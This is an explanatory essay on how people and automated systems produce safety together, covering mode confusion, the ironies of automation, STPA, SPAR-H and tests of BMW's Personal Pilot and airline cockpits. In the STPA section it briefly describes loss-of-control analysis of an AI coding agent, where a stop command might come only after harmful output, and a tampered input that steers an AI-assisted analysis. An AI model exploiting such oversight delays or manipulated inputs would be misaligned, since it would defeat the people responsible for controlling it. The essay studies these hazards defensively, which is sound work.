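# Evaluating how people and automated systems produce safety together

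## What is being evaluated when people and automation share a safety-critical task?

People and automated systems do much safety-critical work together, meaning work in which a mistake can injure or kill. Pilots fly with autopilots, operators watch chemical plants that computers regulate, doctors read scans with software that marks suspicious spots, and drivers let their cars hold a speed or a lane. Engineers can test the machine for faults and examiners can test the person for skill, but neither test shows how safe the two are when they do the task together. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how equipment and work fit people's abilities and limits, investigate this, and more recently so do some researchers who evaluate AI.

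Andre and Degani (1997), in *Do You Know What Mode You're In?*, describe a small incident that shows the gap. Degani was driving in slow traffic on a rainy night and set the cruise control, which holds a car at a chosen speed, to 40 miles per hour. When the rain stopped and the traffic sped up, he pressed the gas pedal to drive at 60. By the time he reached his exit some ten miles later, he had forgotten about the cruise control, and nothing in that type of car showed that it was still on. He planned to lift his foot, let the car coast down the ramp and take the curve into a busy intersection slowly. Just below 40 miles per hour, the cruise control started holding the speed again. The jolt caught him unprepared, he lost control, and the car sped into the intersection, which was empty at that late hour.

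This cruise control would have passed a bench test. It kept the speed the driver had chosen, let him go faster when he wanted to, and resumed control at the set speed, all as designed. Degani would probably have passed a driving test too, because he could handle the car, knew the ramp and had a sensible plan for it. The danger came from the combination of a rule in the machine and a false belief in the driver, so a test has to include both to find it.

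### The joint system

Woods's 1985 paper *Cognitive Technologies* addressed the same problem for the expert systems of the time, which offered a diagnosis or other solution for a person to accept or override. Their builders judged them by how often the solution was right. Woods proposed treating the person and the machine as one system and calling it effective only if it did better than either could alone.

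Woods had reason to expect trouble. In the mathematical models he drew on, a person checking alerts from an automated monitor could make the pair perform considerably better or considerably worse than the monitor alone. The result depended mainly on how readily the monitor raised alerts, how busy the person was and how the person monitored. Even a sensitive detector lost much of its value as evidence if it was biased towards reporting an event or towards staying silent. For example, people learn to ignore a smoke alarm that often goes off during cooking, even if it detects fires very well.

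Bansal and colleagues found that making an AI system as accurate as possible on its own can make the human-AI team perform worse, because people struggle to predict a more complex model. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) cites this finding but still recommends keeping standalone tests, which are fast and cheap, to screen for basic capability. Tests with real participants cost more, so the paper would reserve them mostly for systems close to deployment.

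If a person and an automated system can each stop a mistake, the pair fails only when both miss the same hazard, as *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) points out. This assumes that the person really looks, and that a correct warning from one partner isn't dismissed because the other doubts it. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) concludes from older research that keeping a human in the loop does not guarantee the quality of the resulting judgement. A safety analysis of the machine may also include a guess about what the person will do, as Boeing's did for the 737 MAX airliner.

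The *joint system* is the person or people, the automated system and the procedures that link them, evaluated as one unit. Procedures are included because they determine who watches what and who may override whom, and Degani's car had hardly any.

### Where "sociotechnical" comes from

The idea of judging people and equipment together came out of British coal mines. Trist (1981), who took part in the work, describes its origins in *The evolution of socio-technical systems*. In 1949 the Tavistock Institute of Human Relations in London was studying ways to raise productivity without major capital spending. The newly nationalised coal industry had brought in more machines, but output had not kept pace. Absenteeism averaged 20 per cent and labour disputes were frequent.

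Ken Bamforth, a former miner who was training at the institute, visited his old colliery in South Yorkshire and brought back news of a new seam, the Haighmoor. In the conventional parts of the pit, mechanised "longwall" mining had split the work into single tasks, each done by one man, with supervisors coordinating them. On the Haighmoor, better roof control allowed miners to work a shorter face, and they had formed groups that swapped roles and shifts and largely managed themselves. Trist reports high productivity, low absenteeism and few accidents there.

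Trist concluded that a workplace has a social system (the people) and a technical one (the equipment), hence the term "socio-technical", and that its results depend on how well the two fit. The evidence is suggestive at best. The seams differed in their roof and length of face as well as in how the work was organised, so nobody can say how much each contributed, and Trist was looking back over thirty years at his own discovery. His lasting contribution was to ask whether a different arrangement of people around similar technology gives a different result.

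*Sociotechnical evaluation* measures the outcomes of a technology together with its users and their organisation. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) applies it to AI in three layers: what the system can do, what happens when people use it, and how it affects society. In the paper's example of misinformation, a capability test can show that a model produces false statements. Whether those statements mislead anyone depends on who reads them, in what setting, and whether the application marks its content as synthetic. Any harm to public knowledge depends in turn on factors such as the presence of fact-checking institutions. Evaluating a joint system belongs mostly to the second layer, though staffing, training and shift patterns also affect what happens there.

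### Four ways to share a task

People share tasks with automation in several forms, and an evaluation of one form tells rather little about another.

A person may operate with assistance. For example, a driver steers and brakes, and the car beeps when it drifts out of its lane. The driver performs the task the whole time, so the main concern is whether the beep helps or distracts.

In another arrangement, the machine gives advice and the person decides, as when a navigation app proposes a turn and the driver takes it or drives on. Woods saw a problem with this when the stakes are high, because the user is responsible for the outcome but can only accept or reject what the machine offers. Some users will then find reasons to reject everything. Others will stop overriding the machine altogether, because the consequences for them of a wrong override would be too severe.

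A person who supervises a machine lets it act and watches it throughout. *Mercedes Is Bringing Hands-Free Driving To Certain U.S. Highways In 2027* (DeMattia, November 2026) describes MB.Drive Assist Pro, a Mercedes system that can take a car through a city from start to destination. The driver must still pay attention, keep hands on the wheel and step in whenever necessary. When the machine is an AI system, this arrangement is usually called *human oversight*, meaning that a person monitors the system and can correct or stop it.

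Finally, the person may stand by to take over. For example, a car may let its driver read a book in a traffic jam until it signals the driver to resume driving. This transfer of control from the automation to the person is called a *takeover*. Because the driver has no duty to watch the road before the signal, the seconds after it matter far more than they do for a supervisor who has been watching all along.

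These roles overlap, and people can switch between them. The Mercedes driver supervises but must also be able to take over, and Degani went from driving to supervising and back within one trip by pressing a button and a pedal. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) argue more generally in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* that automation changes the work people do rather than just removing some of it.

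### Bainbridge's ironies

The classic account of how the work changes is *Ironies of Automation*, by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983). It mainly concerns industrial plants in which a computer runs the process and an operator steps in when something goes wrong. Bainbridge argues that the designer regards the operator as unreliable and automates as much as possible, leaving the operator with whatever the designer cannot work out how to automate. These leftover tasks are an arbitrary collection, and the designer may have given little thought to supporting them. They generally consist of monitoring the automation and taking over when it fails.

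Taking over from automation requires skill at the controls, which fades without use. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level with few adjustments and a smooth rise in output, while an inexperienced one overshoots and corrects, so the output swings around the target. An experienced operator who has spent long enough watching a computer do the job may end up controlling the process like an inexperienced one. Operators also tend to have to take over when the process is already going wrong, so they need more skill and a lighter workload than usual.

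Knowledge also fades without use. People more easily recall what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing what follows. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of operators who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation of operators would lack those skills. Operators also need to know what the plant is doing at the moment. Those who controlled a process manually would sometimes arrive fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but an operator suddenly called in by an alarm has to act on very little information.

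Monitoring an automated plant is difficult for people. Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments which found that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. The plant therefore needs automatic alarms, and someone has to notice when the alarms fail. Making operators keep a written log does not solve this, because people can copy down numbers without taking them in. A more fundamental problem is that operators cannot check the computer's decisions in real time, because the company installed it to decide faster and weigh more factors than they can. They can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable, and if human judgement was too weak for the job, it is a poor standard for accepting or rejecting the computer's answer.

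Her last irony is that the more successful the automation is, the less often operators have to intervene, and the more training they need away from the job to stay ready. Simulators help, but they can't reproduce faults that nobody has anticipated, so training has to teach general strategies for handling them.

Bainbridge based her argument on a review of other people's studies and on experience of industrial plants, and she did not measure how much safety is lost at each step. She also allowed for exceptions. Where alarms are frequent, operators get practice during their normal work. Where a process is simple and cheap to shut down, the computer can shut it down and nobody needs to take over. She also accepted that computer help can be useful. In one study she cites, people controlling a single loop did better by hand, but in a busier cockpit simulator they did better with an autopilot.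 Her argument therefore applies most strongly where interventions are rare, urgent and unavoidable, as they are in an aircraft in flight.

A test of newly trained operators on a new system measures them at their best. After two uneventful years, the same people may perform quite differently, even if the machine hasn't changed.

### Modes, and what people believe about them

Degani could control the car well, but on the exit ramp he was wrong about what it would do, so practice would not have helped him. Describing this kind of failure requires a few terms, which his cruise control can illustrate.

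A *mode* is a state in which an automated system follows one set of rules. Andre and Degani distinguish five states of car and driver, and the driver's right foot illustrates why the differences between them matter.

| Level | Cruise control | Who controls the speed | What the car does with no foot on the pedals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Off | Driver | Slows down |
| 2 | On, no speed set | Driver | Slows down |
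| 3 | On, speed stored, but disengaged by the brake | Driver | Slows down until the driver presses "resume" |
| 4 | Engaged, but the driver is overriding it with the gas pedal | Driver | Slows to the set speed, then holds it |
| 5 | Active | Cruise control | Holds the set speed |

*Mode confusion* means that the user is wrong about which mode the system is in or how that mode behaves. The NASA report *Modes in Supervisory Control Systems* traces such problems to mistaking the current mode, misunderstanding how it behaves and failing to predict what comes next. Degani mistook the mode when he acted as though the cruise control were off while he was at level four. Another driver might remember switching it on but think that pressing the gas pedal cancels it. A driver who knew the rules and the mode could still fail to foresee that the car would drop to 40 just before the curve.

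A *mode error* is an action that would be right in the mode the user assumes but is wrong in the actual one. Lifting the foot and letting the car glide into the curve was a mode error because the car was at level four, and the plan suited level two. The jolt that followed was an *automation surprise*, an event in which the automation does something its user did not expect. By then the confusion had lasted for miles without any visible effect, which is one reason such confusion is hard to study.

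A driver with *mode awareness* knows which modes exist, what they do, and which one is active now. The first two belong to the driver's *mental model*, the internal picture of how the system works and what it will do next. Andre and Degani show that improving the driver's mental model through better training would not necessarily have prevented the incident. The switches sit in the same positions at levels two and four, so a driver who understands the device completely but does not remember the last few button presses cannot tell from the controls whether the car will keep slowing down or pick up again at 40. Their argument rests on their own rule that the display should show this information so that the driver does not have to remember it. The rule is open to dispute, since drivers do have memories, but this driver had forgotten after ten miles of ordinary driving.

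*Situation awareness* is broader and includes the world outside the machine. It means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. On the ramp, it would have meant noticing the speed fall towards 40, realising that the cruise control would take over at that speed and expecting the pull before the curve. Degani had the slope and the intersection clearly in mind, but not the automation.

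*Overreliance*, also called automation bias or complacency, is accepting an automated system's output or its silence when it is wrong. Suppose the same car has a dashboard lamp that lights up whenever the cruise control is on, but the bulb has burned out. A driver who sees the dark lamp and concludes that the cruise control is off has relied too much on the lamp. Adding a lamp to fix the mode confusion can therefore lead to overreliance.

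### Outcomes, behaviour and mental states

An evaluation can measure outcomes, behaviour or mental states. For example, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reviews control rooms under guidance that calls for testing hardware, software, procedures and personnel together. Its measures include the plant's performance, how well operators perform their tasks, and their situation awareness and mental workload.

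Outcomes are events in the world, such as a collision, a missed tumour, or a reactor staying within its limits. People ultimately care about outcomes, and some studies of AI measure little else. An *uplift study*, for example, compares what people can do with and without an AI system. But accidents are rare, and many are avoided only by luck. Degani's drive would have counted as safe if only collisions were recorded.

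Behaviour is what the person and the machine do, such as how soon a driver brakes after a jolt or how often an operator checks a gauge. Cameras and logs can capture it, and it varies even when nothing goes wrong. But the same behaviour can reflect different understandings of the automation. For example, a driver who expects the cruise control to hold 40 and a driver who has forgotten about it can both lift off the gas at the same moment.

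These two drivers differ only in their beliefs, and nobody can observe beliefs directly, just as nobody can directly observe attention or workload. An experimenter can stop the car and ask which mode is active, but the question may remind the driver of the cruise control. The experimenter can instead infer the belief from eye movements or reaction times, but this raises the question of *construct validity*, or how well a measure captures what it is said to measure. Even a correct answer does not show that the driver would use that knowledge when needed. Some pilots in simulator experiments could explain the automation afterwards but had failed to use that knowledge when they needed it.

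The NRC guidance uses pass/fail measures to determine whether a design is acceptable and diagnostic measures to help explain why people performed as they did. For the cruise control, the car's speed at the intersection could be a pass/fail measure. The designer would have to ask what the driver thought was switched on to learn that the car needed a lamp.

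## How can dangerous interactions be found before the system is in use?

Degani's cruise control surprised him on an exit ramp. Its engineers could have found the problem at a desk by listing what the driver and the car can each do and checking which combinations go wrong. Methods for doing this need few test users or none, so a team can apply them while the design is still easy to change. In model checking, a computer does part of the search on a formal model of the design, but most of these methods depend on human judgement.

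### Tracing unsafe commands with STPA

Traditional hazard analysis mostly looks for parts that can break. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to cover accidents in which every part works. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a Tupolev airliner landing in Moscow in 2012. It touched down softly in a crosswind, so the switches that sense weight on the wheels did not register a landing, and the thrust reversers that normally slow the plane did not deploy. The pilots assumed the reversers would work as always and applied high engine power to stop sooner. Instead, the plane sped up and hit a highway embankment.

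STPA has four steps, illustrated here with a car that steers itself on the motorway and lets the driver do other things until it requests a takeover.

The analyst first identifies *losses*, the outcomes that the people concerned find unacceptable, such as injury or damage to the car. The analyst then identifies *hazards*, which are states of the whole system that would lead to a loss under worst-case conditions. The car leaving its lane is a hazard, but driver distraction is only a possible cause of one. Leveson and Thomas want to leave causes out at this stage because they narrow the search too early. The analyst then turns each hazard into a safety constraint, in this case that the car must stay in its lane.

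The second step is to draw a diagram called the *control structure*, which shows who gives commands to whom and what information comes back. The driver is above the automation, which is above the steering, brakes and engine. Downward arrows are commands, and upward arrows are feedback, such as a dashboard icon. An arrow does not mean that anyone obeys the command or notices the icon. Drawing the diagram can already expose a flaw, such as a driver being responsible for a decision but getting no feedback to base it on.

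In the third step, the analyst takes each command and works out when it would be hazardous. Leveson and Thomas distinguish four kinds of *unsafe control action* and describe the list as provably complete. For the command "driver takes back steering", the results might look like this:

| Kind of unsafe control action | Example |
|---|---|
| Not provided | The car reaches roadworks that it cannot handle, and the driver does not take back the steering |
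| Provided when it creates a hazard | The driver takes back the steering while the car is avoiding an obstacle, and steers into it |
| Too early, too late or out of order | The driver switches the automation off first and reaches for the wheel afterwards |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The driver takes the wheel, then lets go while no system is steering |

Every entry includes the circumstances, because taking the wheel is usually harmless. The entries describe the actual situation and leave out what the driver believes. The analyst considers beliefs in the fourth step, when looking for *causal scenarios* that explain why someone would act this way.

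STPA assumes that every controller acts on an internal model of the thing it controls, which for a person is a mental model. The driver in the last row may have let go because he thought the car had resumed steering. The analyst then has to explain why he thought so. The dashboard may have shown the wrong icon, or changed it too late, or the driver may have misread the right one. The car may also have had no such icon, as with Degani's cruise control. Each explanation calls for a different repair, so the analyst can't stop at "driver error".

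The analyst must also consider cases in which the driver gives a reasonable command but the car doesn't carry it out. For example, a sensor might fail to detect that the driver's hands are on the wheel.

According to Leveson and Thomas, STPA found everything that older methods found in comparative evaluations, and more, at a much lower cost. They are not neutral, since STPA is their own method, and for details of the evaluations they refer readers to presentations at STPA workshops. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes STPA as labour-intensive and its cost, rather than its value, as the main obstacle to wider use. Both could be right, since STPA could cost less than older methods but still more than most teams will spend.

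### STPA for AI systems

Recent applications to AI have found many timing problems. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) analyses MammoBot, a prototype with two robotic arms that support patients who lack the upper-body strength to hold a position for a breast X-ray. Staff can't hold these patients because of the radiation. The team mapped the procedure with radiographers, roboticists and patient representatives. They then combined STPA with a check of what would happen at each step if the robot skipped it, did it unprompted, did it early or late, or got a value such as the force wrong.

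Many of the hazards came from mismatched timing, premature actions and misread system states rather than broken components. Training the patient can do little to prevent these problems, because she encounters the robot only about once every three years. The team therefore added requirements that restrict what the robot may do, so that safety depends less on people acting at the right moment.

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, studied an AI agent that writes code inside the company that developed it. They used public documents to model a generic company. In their model, the safety team, the software engineers and the agent are all controllers of the company's code. One unsafe control action is commanding the agent to stop only after it has produced harmful output. The safety team may have seen the problem in time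 but had to go through a slow approval procedure, or the warning may have been stuck in a queue. Testing the AI model alone would not reveal either delay.

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) describes control actions with the wrong timing or duration as particularly challenging, because AI systems and the people controlling them can act at very different speeds. The cause of a dangerous interaction may also lie outside the control room, since a control structure can include training, human oversight and government regulation (*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, 2025).

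In the coding-agent study, Carlucci and colleagues expect that other analysts would draw a different control structure from the same documents and find different hazards. They did not confirm that any of the hazards they found occurs in practice, and they did not rank them, because the necessary data on incidents and workloads are not public. A company could use their list to decide where to look for problems, but not which to fix first.

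They also had a language model propose candidate scenarios, and they warn that this can skew which scenarios analysts consider. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* applies STPA to such AI-assisted analysis tools. The hazards it identifies include a tampered system description that steers the analysis and a report emailed with unresolved errors.

### Putting a number on human error

STPA produces a list without probabilities, but an analyst estimating the risk of a reactor accident needs them, both for a pump failing and for the operators failing to respond. *Human reliability analysis* estimates the probability that the operators fail to respond.

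SPAR-H (Standardized Plant Analysis Risk–Human Reliability Analysis) is a widely used method in the nuclear industry. The analyst first classifies a task as diagnosis (working out what is happening and what to do) or action (carrying out a known procedure). The reference page *SPAR-H* gives a base error probability of 1 in 100 for diagnosis and 1 in 1,000 for action. The analyst then rates eight conditions, including available time, stress and complexity, and multiplies the base probability by a factor for each. NRC guidance adds a lower limit on the result and a step for dependence between errors, since a crew that has just made one mistake may be more likely to make another.

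Suppose an alarm sounds and the operators have to work out which valve is stuck. They have barely enough time, which in the method's 2005 manual multiplies the error probability by 10, and they are under high stress, which doubles it:

0.01 × 10 × 2 = 0.2

The estimate is that they will get it wrong one time in five. If the display is also poor, the manual adds another factor of 10, and simple multiplication gives 2, which is impossible for a probability. When three or more conditions are unfavourable, the manual therefore prescribes a correction, in which *B* is the base probability and *M* is the product of all the factors:

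probability of error = *B* × *M* / (*B* × (*M* − 1) + 1)

With *B* = 0.01 and *M* = 200, this comes to 2 / 2.99, or about 0.67.

The result is less precise than it looks. Boring and Blackman, of Idaho National Laboratory, observed that SPAR-H was widely used although its source documents did not make clear where the multipliers came from. Most of them come from THERP, an older method of human reliability analysis. Multiplying the factors also treats them as independent, but a shortage of time tends to cause stress, so the example may count the same pressure twice. Takao, Takeda and Kitada (2022) examined this problem in *Impact of Correlation between Performance Shaping Factors on Their Multipliers*.

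The question of how to combine factors remains in newer methods, such as the NRC's IDHEAS-ECA. In this method, the analyst divides a human action into detection, understanding, decision-making, execution and coordination between teams, and considers how each could fail. The NRC later paid the research laboratory PNNL to evaluate the technical basis for how the method combines its factors.

Leveson and Thomas reject this approach for people and software. A failure probability makes sense for events that follow a stable random pattern, as the wear of a pump might, but they argue that neither humans nor software satisfy this assumption. Degani's mistake partly supports them, because it resulted from a particular rule in the car and a particular drive, and an average error rate for drivers would have revealed neither. An analyst also has to think of an error before rating it, and one who overlooked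 the cruise control's return at 40 miles per hour would not have listed Degani's mistake.

SPAR-H is still useful where the errors are well known. An analyst who compares two control-room designs under the same assumptions can learn which condition contributes most to the estimate, even if an estimate of 0.2 poorly predicts how often real operators will fail.

### Inspection by experts

A quicker option is for experts to check a design against a list of principles, known as *heuristics*, and note any violations. The usual lists concern ease of use. In *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*, Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025) propose fourteen heuristics for how well a technology supports teamwork with people. These heuristics cover detecting events, making sense of them, adapting, shifting perspective and coordinating.

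One heuristic is that users must be able to identify every relevant signal and tell it apart from the others. Degani's car would have failed this test because it gave no signal that the cruise control was on. Another heuristic is to show data in context. For example, a hospital monitor may keep sounding a low-heart-rate alarm for a marathon runner with a low resting rate. Staff who can see the runner's normal rate will know that the threshold is wrong for this patient.

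The team drew on 120 articles and revised its list of heuristics twice. Eight practitioners first used the list to evaluate five designs. Thirteen others then applied the revised version to two technologies each, scoring every heuristic from 1 (clearly violated) to 5 (clearly applied) and giving a reason. Their comments helped make the heuristics clearer and easier to apply, but can't show that a design with high scores leads to fewer errors. An inspector can also approve every screen of a car's display and miss what happens when the car switches modes.

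### A car-safety standard applied to mode confusion

The Dutch Ministry of Infrastructure and Water Management is considering whether the approval of new vehicle types should include the interaction between car and driver, and it wanted to know whether an existing engineering standard, ISO 21448, could help. In a study for the ministry, the research organisation TNO tried the standard out on mode confusion, focusing on switches between modes. *Application of SOTIF for the assessment of HMIs* (van der Ploeg, Subraveti and colleagues, 2025) describes the results. SOTIF stands for "safety of the intended functionality", the subject of the standard, and HMI for human-machine interface.

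ISO 21448 covers dangers in a car that is working as designed, while a companion standard, ISO 26262, covers electronic faults. Under ISO 21448, engineers look for a *functional insufficiency*, such as a camera that cannot pick out low-contrast objects, and for the *triggering condition* that exposes it, such as fog. The standard also covers foreseeable misuse, such as a driver turning on a motorway feature in a city. TNO extended this reasoning to the interface, so a warning that drivers misunderstand also counts as an insufficiency.

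The team worked with three causes of mode confusion. A driver may misperceive what the car is doing, for instance by thinking the cruise control is braking for traffic when the car is only slowing on a hill. A driver may also misunderstand the system, for instance by expecting automatic emergency braking to react to animals when it only detects vehicles. Finally, a driver may misjudge what the system's behaviour means for safety and look away from the road when the car still needs supervision. Looking away for this reason is close to overreliance, so TNO's "mode confusion" covers more than mistakes about which mode is active or what it does.

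The assessor first uses the owner's manual to list the car's modes, the conditions for each and the ways to switch between them. For each change of mode, the assessor then draws an interaction diagram with the automation, the interface and the driver side by side. Arrows show every signal and action passing between them, and the driver's part has separate boxes for perceiving, comprehending and deciding.

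Each arrow is then checked for a short list of possible failures: the recipient doesn't perceive the signal, perceives it without interpreting it, or interprets it wrongly. The same checks apply to signals from the driver to the car, which has to register what the driver does and treat it as the right command. The possible failures are used to build a test matrix, a table that gives the starting mode, the expected final mode and the variations to try for each test, with space for the assessor to record what happened on the road.

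### The BMW tests

TNO's team drove a BMW 740d near Düsseldorf. The car had eight modes, from manual driving to Personal Pilot, a Level 3 system. A driver has to supervise a Level 2 system, but only has to be ready to take over from a Level 3 system. Personal Pilot works only in motorway queues below 60 km/h. The manual lists more than thirty conditions for using it, including a dry road, mobile phone reception, enough washer fluid and a driver who isn't wearing gloves.

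One test covered the change from a hands-on Level 2 mode to a hands-off one. According to the manual, the car offers the hands-off mode "automatically" when conditions allow. Even though the assessors had studied the manual, they wrongly took this to mean that the car would switch by itself, and they wondered during the drive why it did not. The display showed that the hands-off mode was ready, but the mode started only when the driver let go of the wheel. The on-screen message mentioned keeping the hands in a comfortable position near the wheel but included no direct instruction to take them off.

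In the more serious case, Personal Pilot had been active for only a few seconds when the slow traffic ahead sped up. The car immediately asked the driver to take over, without the advance warning it gives in some other situations. He saw the gap ahead growing and pressed the accelerator to the floor, but the car did not respond. According to the main text of the report, he was touching the steering wheel too lightly for the car to detect, but according to the test log, he was not touching it at all. Once he gripped the wheel firmly, the accelerator worked and he drove off.

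Van der Ploeg and colleagues identify two insufficiencies here. The driver noticed the warning but misinterpreted it, thinking that taking over meant controlling the speed. The car detected the pedal input but did not treat it as a takeover. For a moment he believed he was driving while the car was still in Personal Pilot.

The car was complying with UN Regulation 157, which governs automated lane-keeping systems and allows the accelerator to end the automated mode only if the driver is also holding the steering wheel. Without this sensible requirement, pressing the pedal could leave a moving car with nobody steering. But according to the test log, the accelerator did take effect in the car's assisted modes, including the hands-off one. A driver used to those modes has good reason to expect the same in Personal Pilot, the automated mode. The report concludes that if the unresponsive pedal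 is an insufficiency, the regulation itself is a possible cause of mode confusion. A compliant car could still be clearer, for example by telling a driver who presses the pedal to hold the wheel as well.

This incident is decent evidence for the desk analysis. The team had derived fifteen possible failures for this handover from the manual, by applying the three checklist items to five signals and actions. One was that the car would register the driver's takeover without treating it as valid, and this is what happened. However, the checklist generates all fifteen mechanically and does not indicate which will matter. The team also used its road tests to decide which changes of mode to examine closely, so the study does not show that an assessor with only the manual would have picked this handover.

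Driving also showed that the failure was more likely when the traffic ahead was pulling away. When it wasn't, other drivers on the team handled the same request well because taking the wheel was the obvious thing to do.

On another occasion, the car approached roadworks and displayed a message that Personal Pilot was "ending soon", with no countdown. The driver took it for an early reminder. He was watching the road, so he reacted promptly when the takeover request followed. The team was concerned that a driver looking at a phone might expect to have half a minute to take over, when the car may allow only five to ten seconds or less. The concern is plausible, but the team did not test a distracted driver or measure how long people think "soon" is.

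### What TNO's method cannot find or quantify

Van der Ploeg and colleagues write that their method can identify every possible insufficiency if the diagrams contain every interaction between driver and car, but that they don't know how to obtain such a complete set. They examined changes from one mode to another, but confusion can also arise while the mode stays the same, as Degani's did. The triggering conditions are just as hard to list completely. The accelerator problem appeared only when a queue formed and dissolved within seconds, and the team thinks its test matrix probably missed other such conditions.

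The study also doesn't estimate how often the confusion would occur or how much harm would follow. A full assessment under ISO 21448 would include both estimates and compare the risk with a limit. Without them, an approval authority can't tell whether the unresponsive accelerator is a nuisance in slow traffic or a reason to reject the car.

The results also depend on who is driving. TNO assumed a driver who relies on the manual alone, but doubted that people read such long manuals thoroughly. Drivers may bring habits from another manufacturer's car, and an assessor who has tested many cars may no longer be confused by things that would confuse a buyer. TNO suggests that the authority could instead ask the manufacturer for "irrefutable proof" that the possible failures do not occur, in which case the authority might not have to run the experiments itself. For a failure such as misreading a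 warning, this proof would probably require tests on drivers who have never seen the warning.

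## How is mode confusion measured in pilots and drivers?

Mode confusion can go unnoticed, as Degani's did until his exit, so researchers have to create situations in which a confused person acts differently, looks at different things or gives different answers from someone who understands the system. They did this with pilots well before drivers of automated cars.

### Turning pilots' complaints into tests

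Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, studied how airline pilots use the flight management system of the Boeing 737-300. Pilots type a route into this computer, with altitudes and speeds along the way, and it flies the plane accordingly. When plans change, they can instead dial a single target, such as a new heading, into another panel and press the button for the matching mode. Short labels on a display in front of each pilot show which modes are active. Some modes also change automatically, for example when the plane reaches its target altitude.

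Sarter and Woods first sent a questionnaire to 887 pilots at one airline, asking them to describe times when the system had surprised them, and 135 replied. In one incident, air traffic control had told a crew to level off at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000, but the crew had not updated the altitude in the computer, so the plane did not start its descent at the planned point. By the time the pilots had worked out why, the plane had slowed from 280 to 190 knots. The computer then put it into a descent of 6,000 feet per minute to get back to its path. Another 28 reports described mode changes the pilots had not commanded.

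Such reports can't show how common the problems are. Pilots with a problem to report may have been more likely to reply, and pilots can't report a misunderstanding that hasn't yet surprised them. Sarter and Woods therefore used the reports, along with observations of pilots in training, to design a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. The flight included a series of *probes*, which are events or questions that someone who misunderstands the automation is likely to get wrong.

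Twenty airline pilots flew the 60-minute scenario one at a time, with an instructor acting as both the second pilot and air traffic control. Fourteen had flown the aircraft in service and averaged about 1,000 hours in computerised cockpits, while the other six were finishing their training for the aircraft. An observer sat behind each pilot, triggered failures and noted the pilot's actions on a prepared sheet. In quiet moments, the experimenters also asked about situations they had no time to simulate.

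Fewer than six pilots had difficulty with routine tasks such as changing the route or flying a holding pattern. But on seven of the probes, more than 14 showed deficiencies.

One of these probes was a question about aborting a takeoff at 40 knots with the autothrottle on. The autothrottle moves the engine levers, and below 64 knots it keeps pushing them towards takeoff thrust. If a pilot pulls the levers back without disconnecting it, they may move forward again. Sixteen of the 20 pilots did not mention disconnecting the autothrottle. When the experimenters asked about it directly, three of the 16 realised their omission and two were unsure. The other four pilots answered correctly at once, but one of them thought disconnecting it was just standard procedure and did not know the reason.

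Pilots also had trouble with the approach mode, which guides the plane down to the runway. Once it has locked on to the runway's radio signals, there are three ways to switch it off. Three pilots knew all three ways, three knew two, and seven knew none. The remaining seven suggested at least one method that works and at least one that does not. If air traffic control told them to turn away immediately to avoid another aircraft, they might not have time to try several buttons.

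The experimenters also looked for errors in flight, not just wrong answers. Eight pilots, five of them experienced, switched on the approach mode without first selecting a lower altitude, and were surprised when the plane did not descend. The experimenters also cut off the radio signal that guides the descent, which made a marker and some guidance bars disappear from the main display. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking at that display.

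Experience helped with some of this. Five of the six pilots in training entered a new target at least once without activating the mode that would pursue it, compared with two of the 14 experienced pilots. But the experienced pilots also had gaps in their understanding, often without knowing it. After the flight, one pilot commented, "I never knew that I did not know this." Pilots can rely for years on a few familiar methods, so they may never encounter the situations that would expose a misunderstanding. Surveys that ask pilots to rate their own understanding will therefore tend to miss these gaps.

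Sarter and Woods deliberately chose situations that would cause trouble, so their failure rates cannot be read as error rates in service. Their takeoff probe also tested what pilots said, and some pilots argued afterwards that they would have held the levers back by hand. Sarter and Woods doubted this, because a pilot who does not expect the levers to move has little reason to hold them.

Pilots still made mode errors and experienced automation surprises in a later full-mission simulation of the Airbus A-320, then among the most automated airliners. They also had more opportunities to intervene too late or not at all when the automation did something undesirable, possibly because it acted more independently. An experimenter who records only wrong button presses would miss these failures.

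### What pilots look at

The labels show the active modes, so researchers can also track whether pilots look at them. Boeing research cited by the Flight Safety Foundation (2008) found that pilots miss 30 to 40 per cent of label changes, even though a green box briefly highlights each one.

*What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000) describes the design of an experiment by Boeing, NASA and the University of Illinois. The experiment investigated whether monitoring fails because pilots look in the wrong places or because they do not know what to expect from the automation. Twenty pilots from two US airlines flew for an hour from San Francisco to Los Angeles in a Boeing 747-400 simulator that recorded where they looked. During the flight, they received a new runway, new altitude limits and instructions that took them off their programmed route. The experimenters also displayed false mode labels at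 several points to see whether the pilots would notice.

The pilots watched basic flight data much more than the mode labels, and they often failed to notice automatic mode changes or to check modes they had selected themselves. Even when they looked at a label, they did not always understand it. In one event, the plane was cruising in a mode that would keep it from descending at the planned point. *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness*, by Mumaw and Billman, reports that four of the 20 pilots made sure the right mode was active in time. Nine of the other 16 had looked at the label showing the wrong mode but did not change the mode.

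Using eye tracking alone, the experimenters would have counted these nine pilots as monitoring the mode. The pilots may have looked at the label without taking it in, or read it correctly without knowing that this mode would prevent the descent. To help distinguish these explanations, the experimenters also tested the pilots' knowledge of the modes after the flight.

Gaze can also mislead because a pilot may be looking at a display while listening to a complicated radio message or thinking about a holiday. Someone who never looks at the mode label may still know the mode. Björklund, Alfredson and Dekker tracked the eyes of two-pilot crews and found that the crews kept track of the autopilot in various ways and relied little on the labels.

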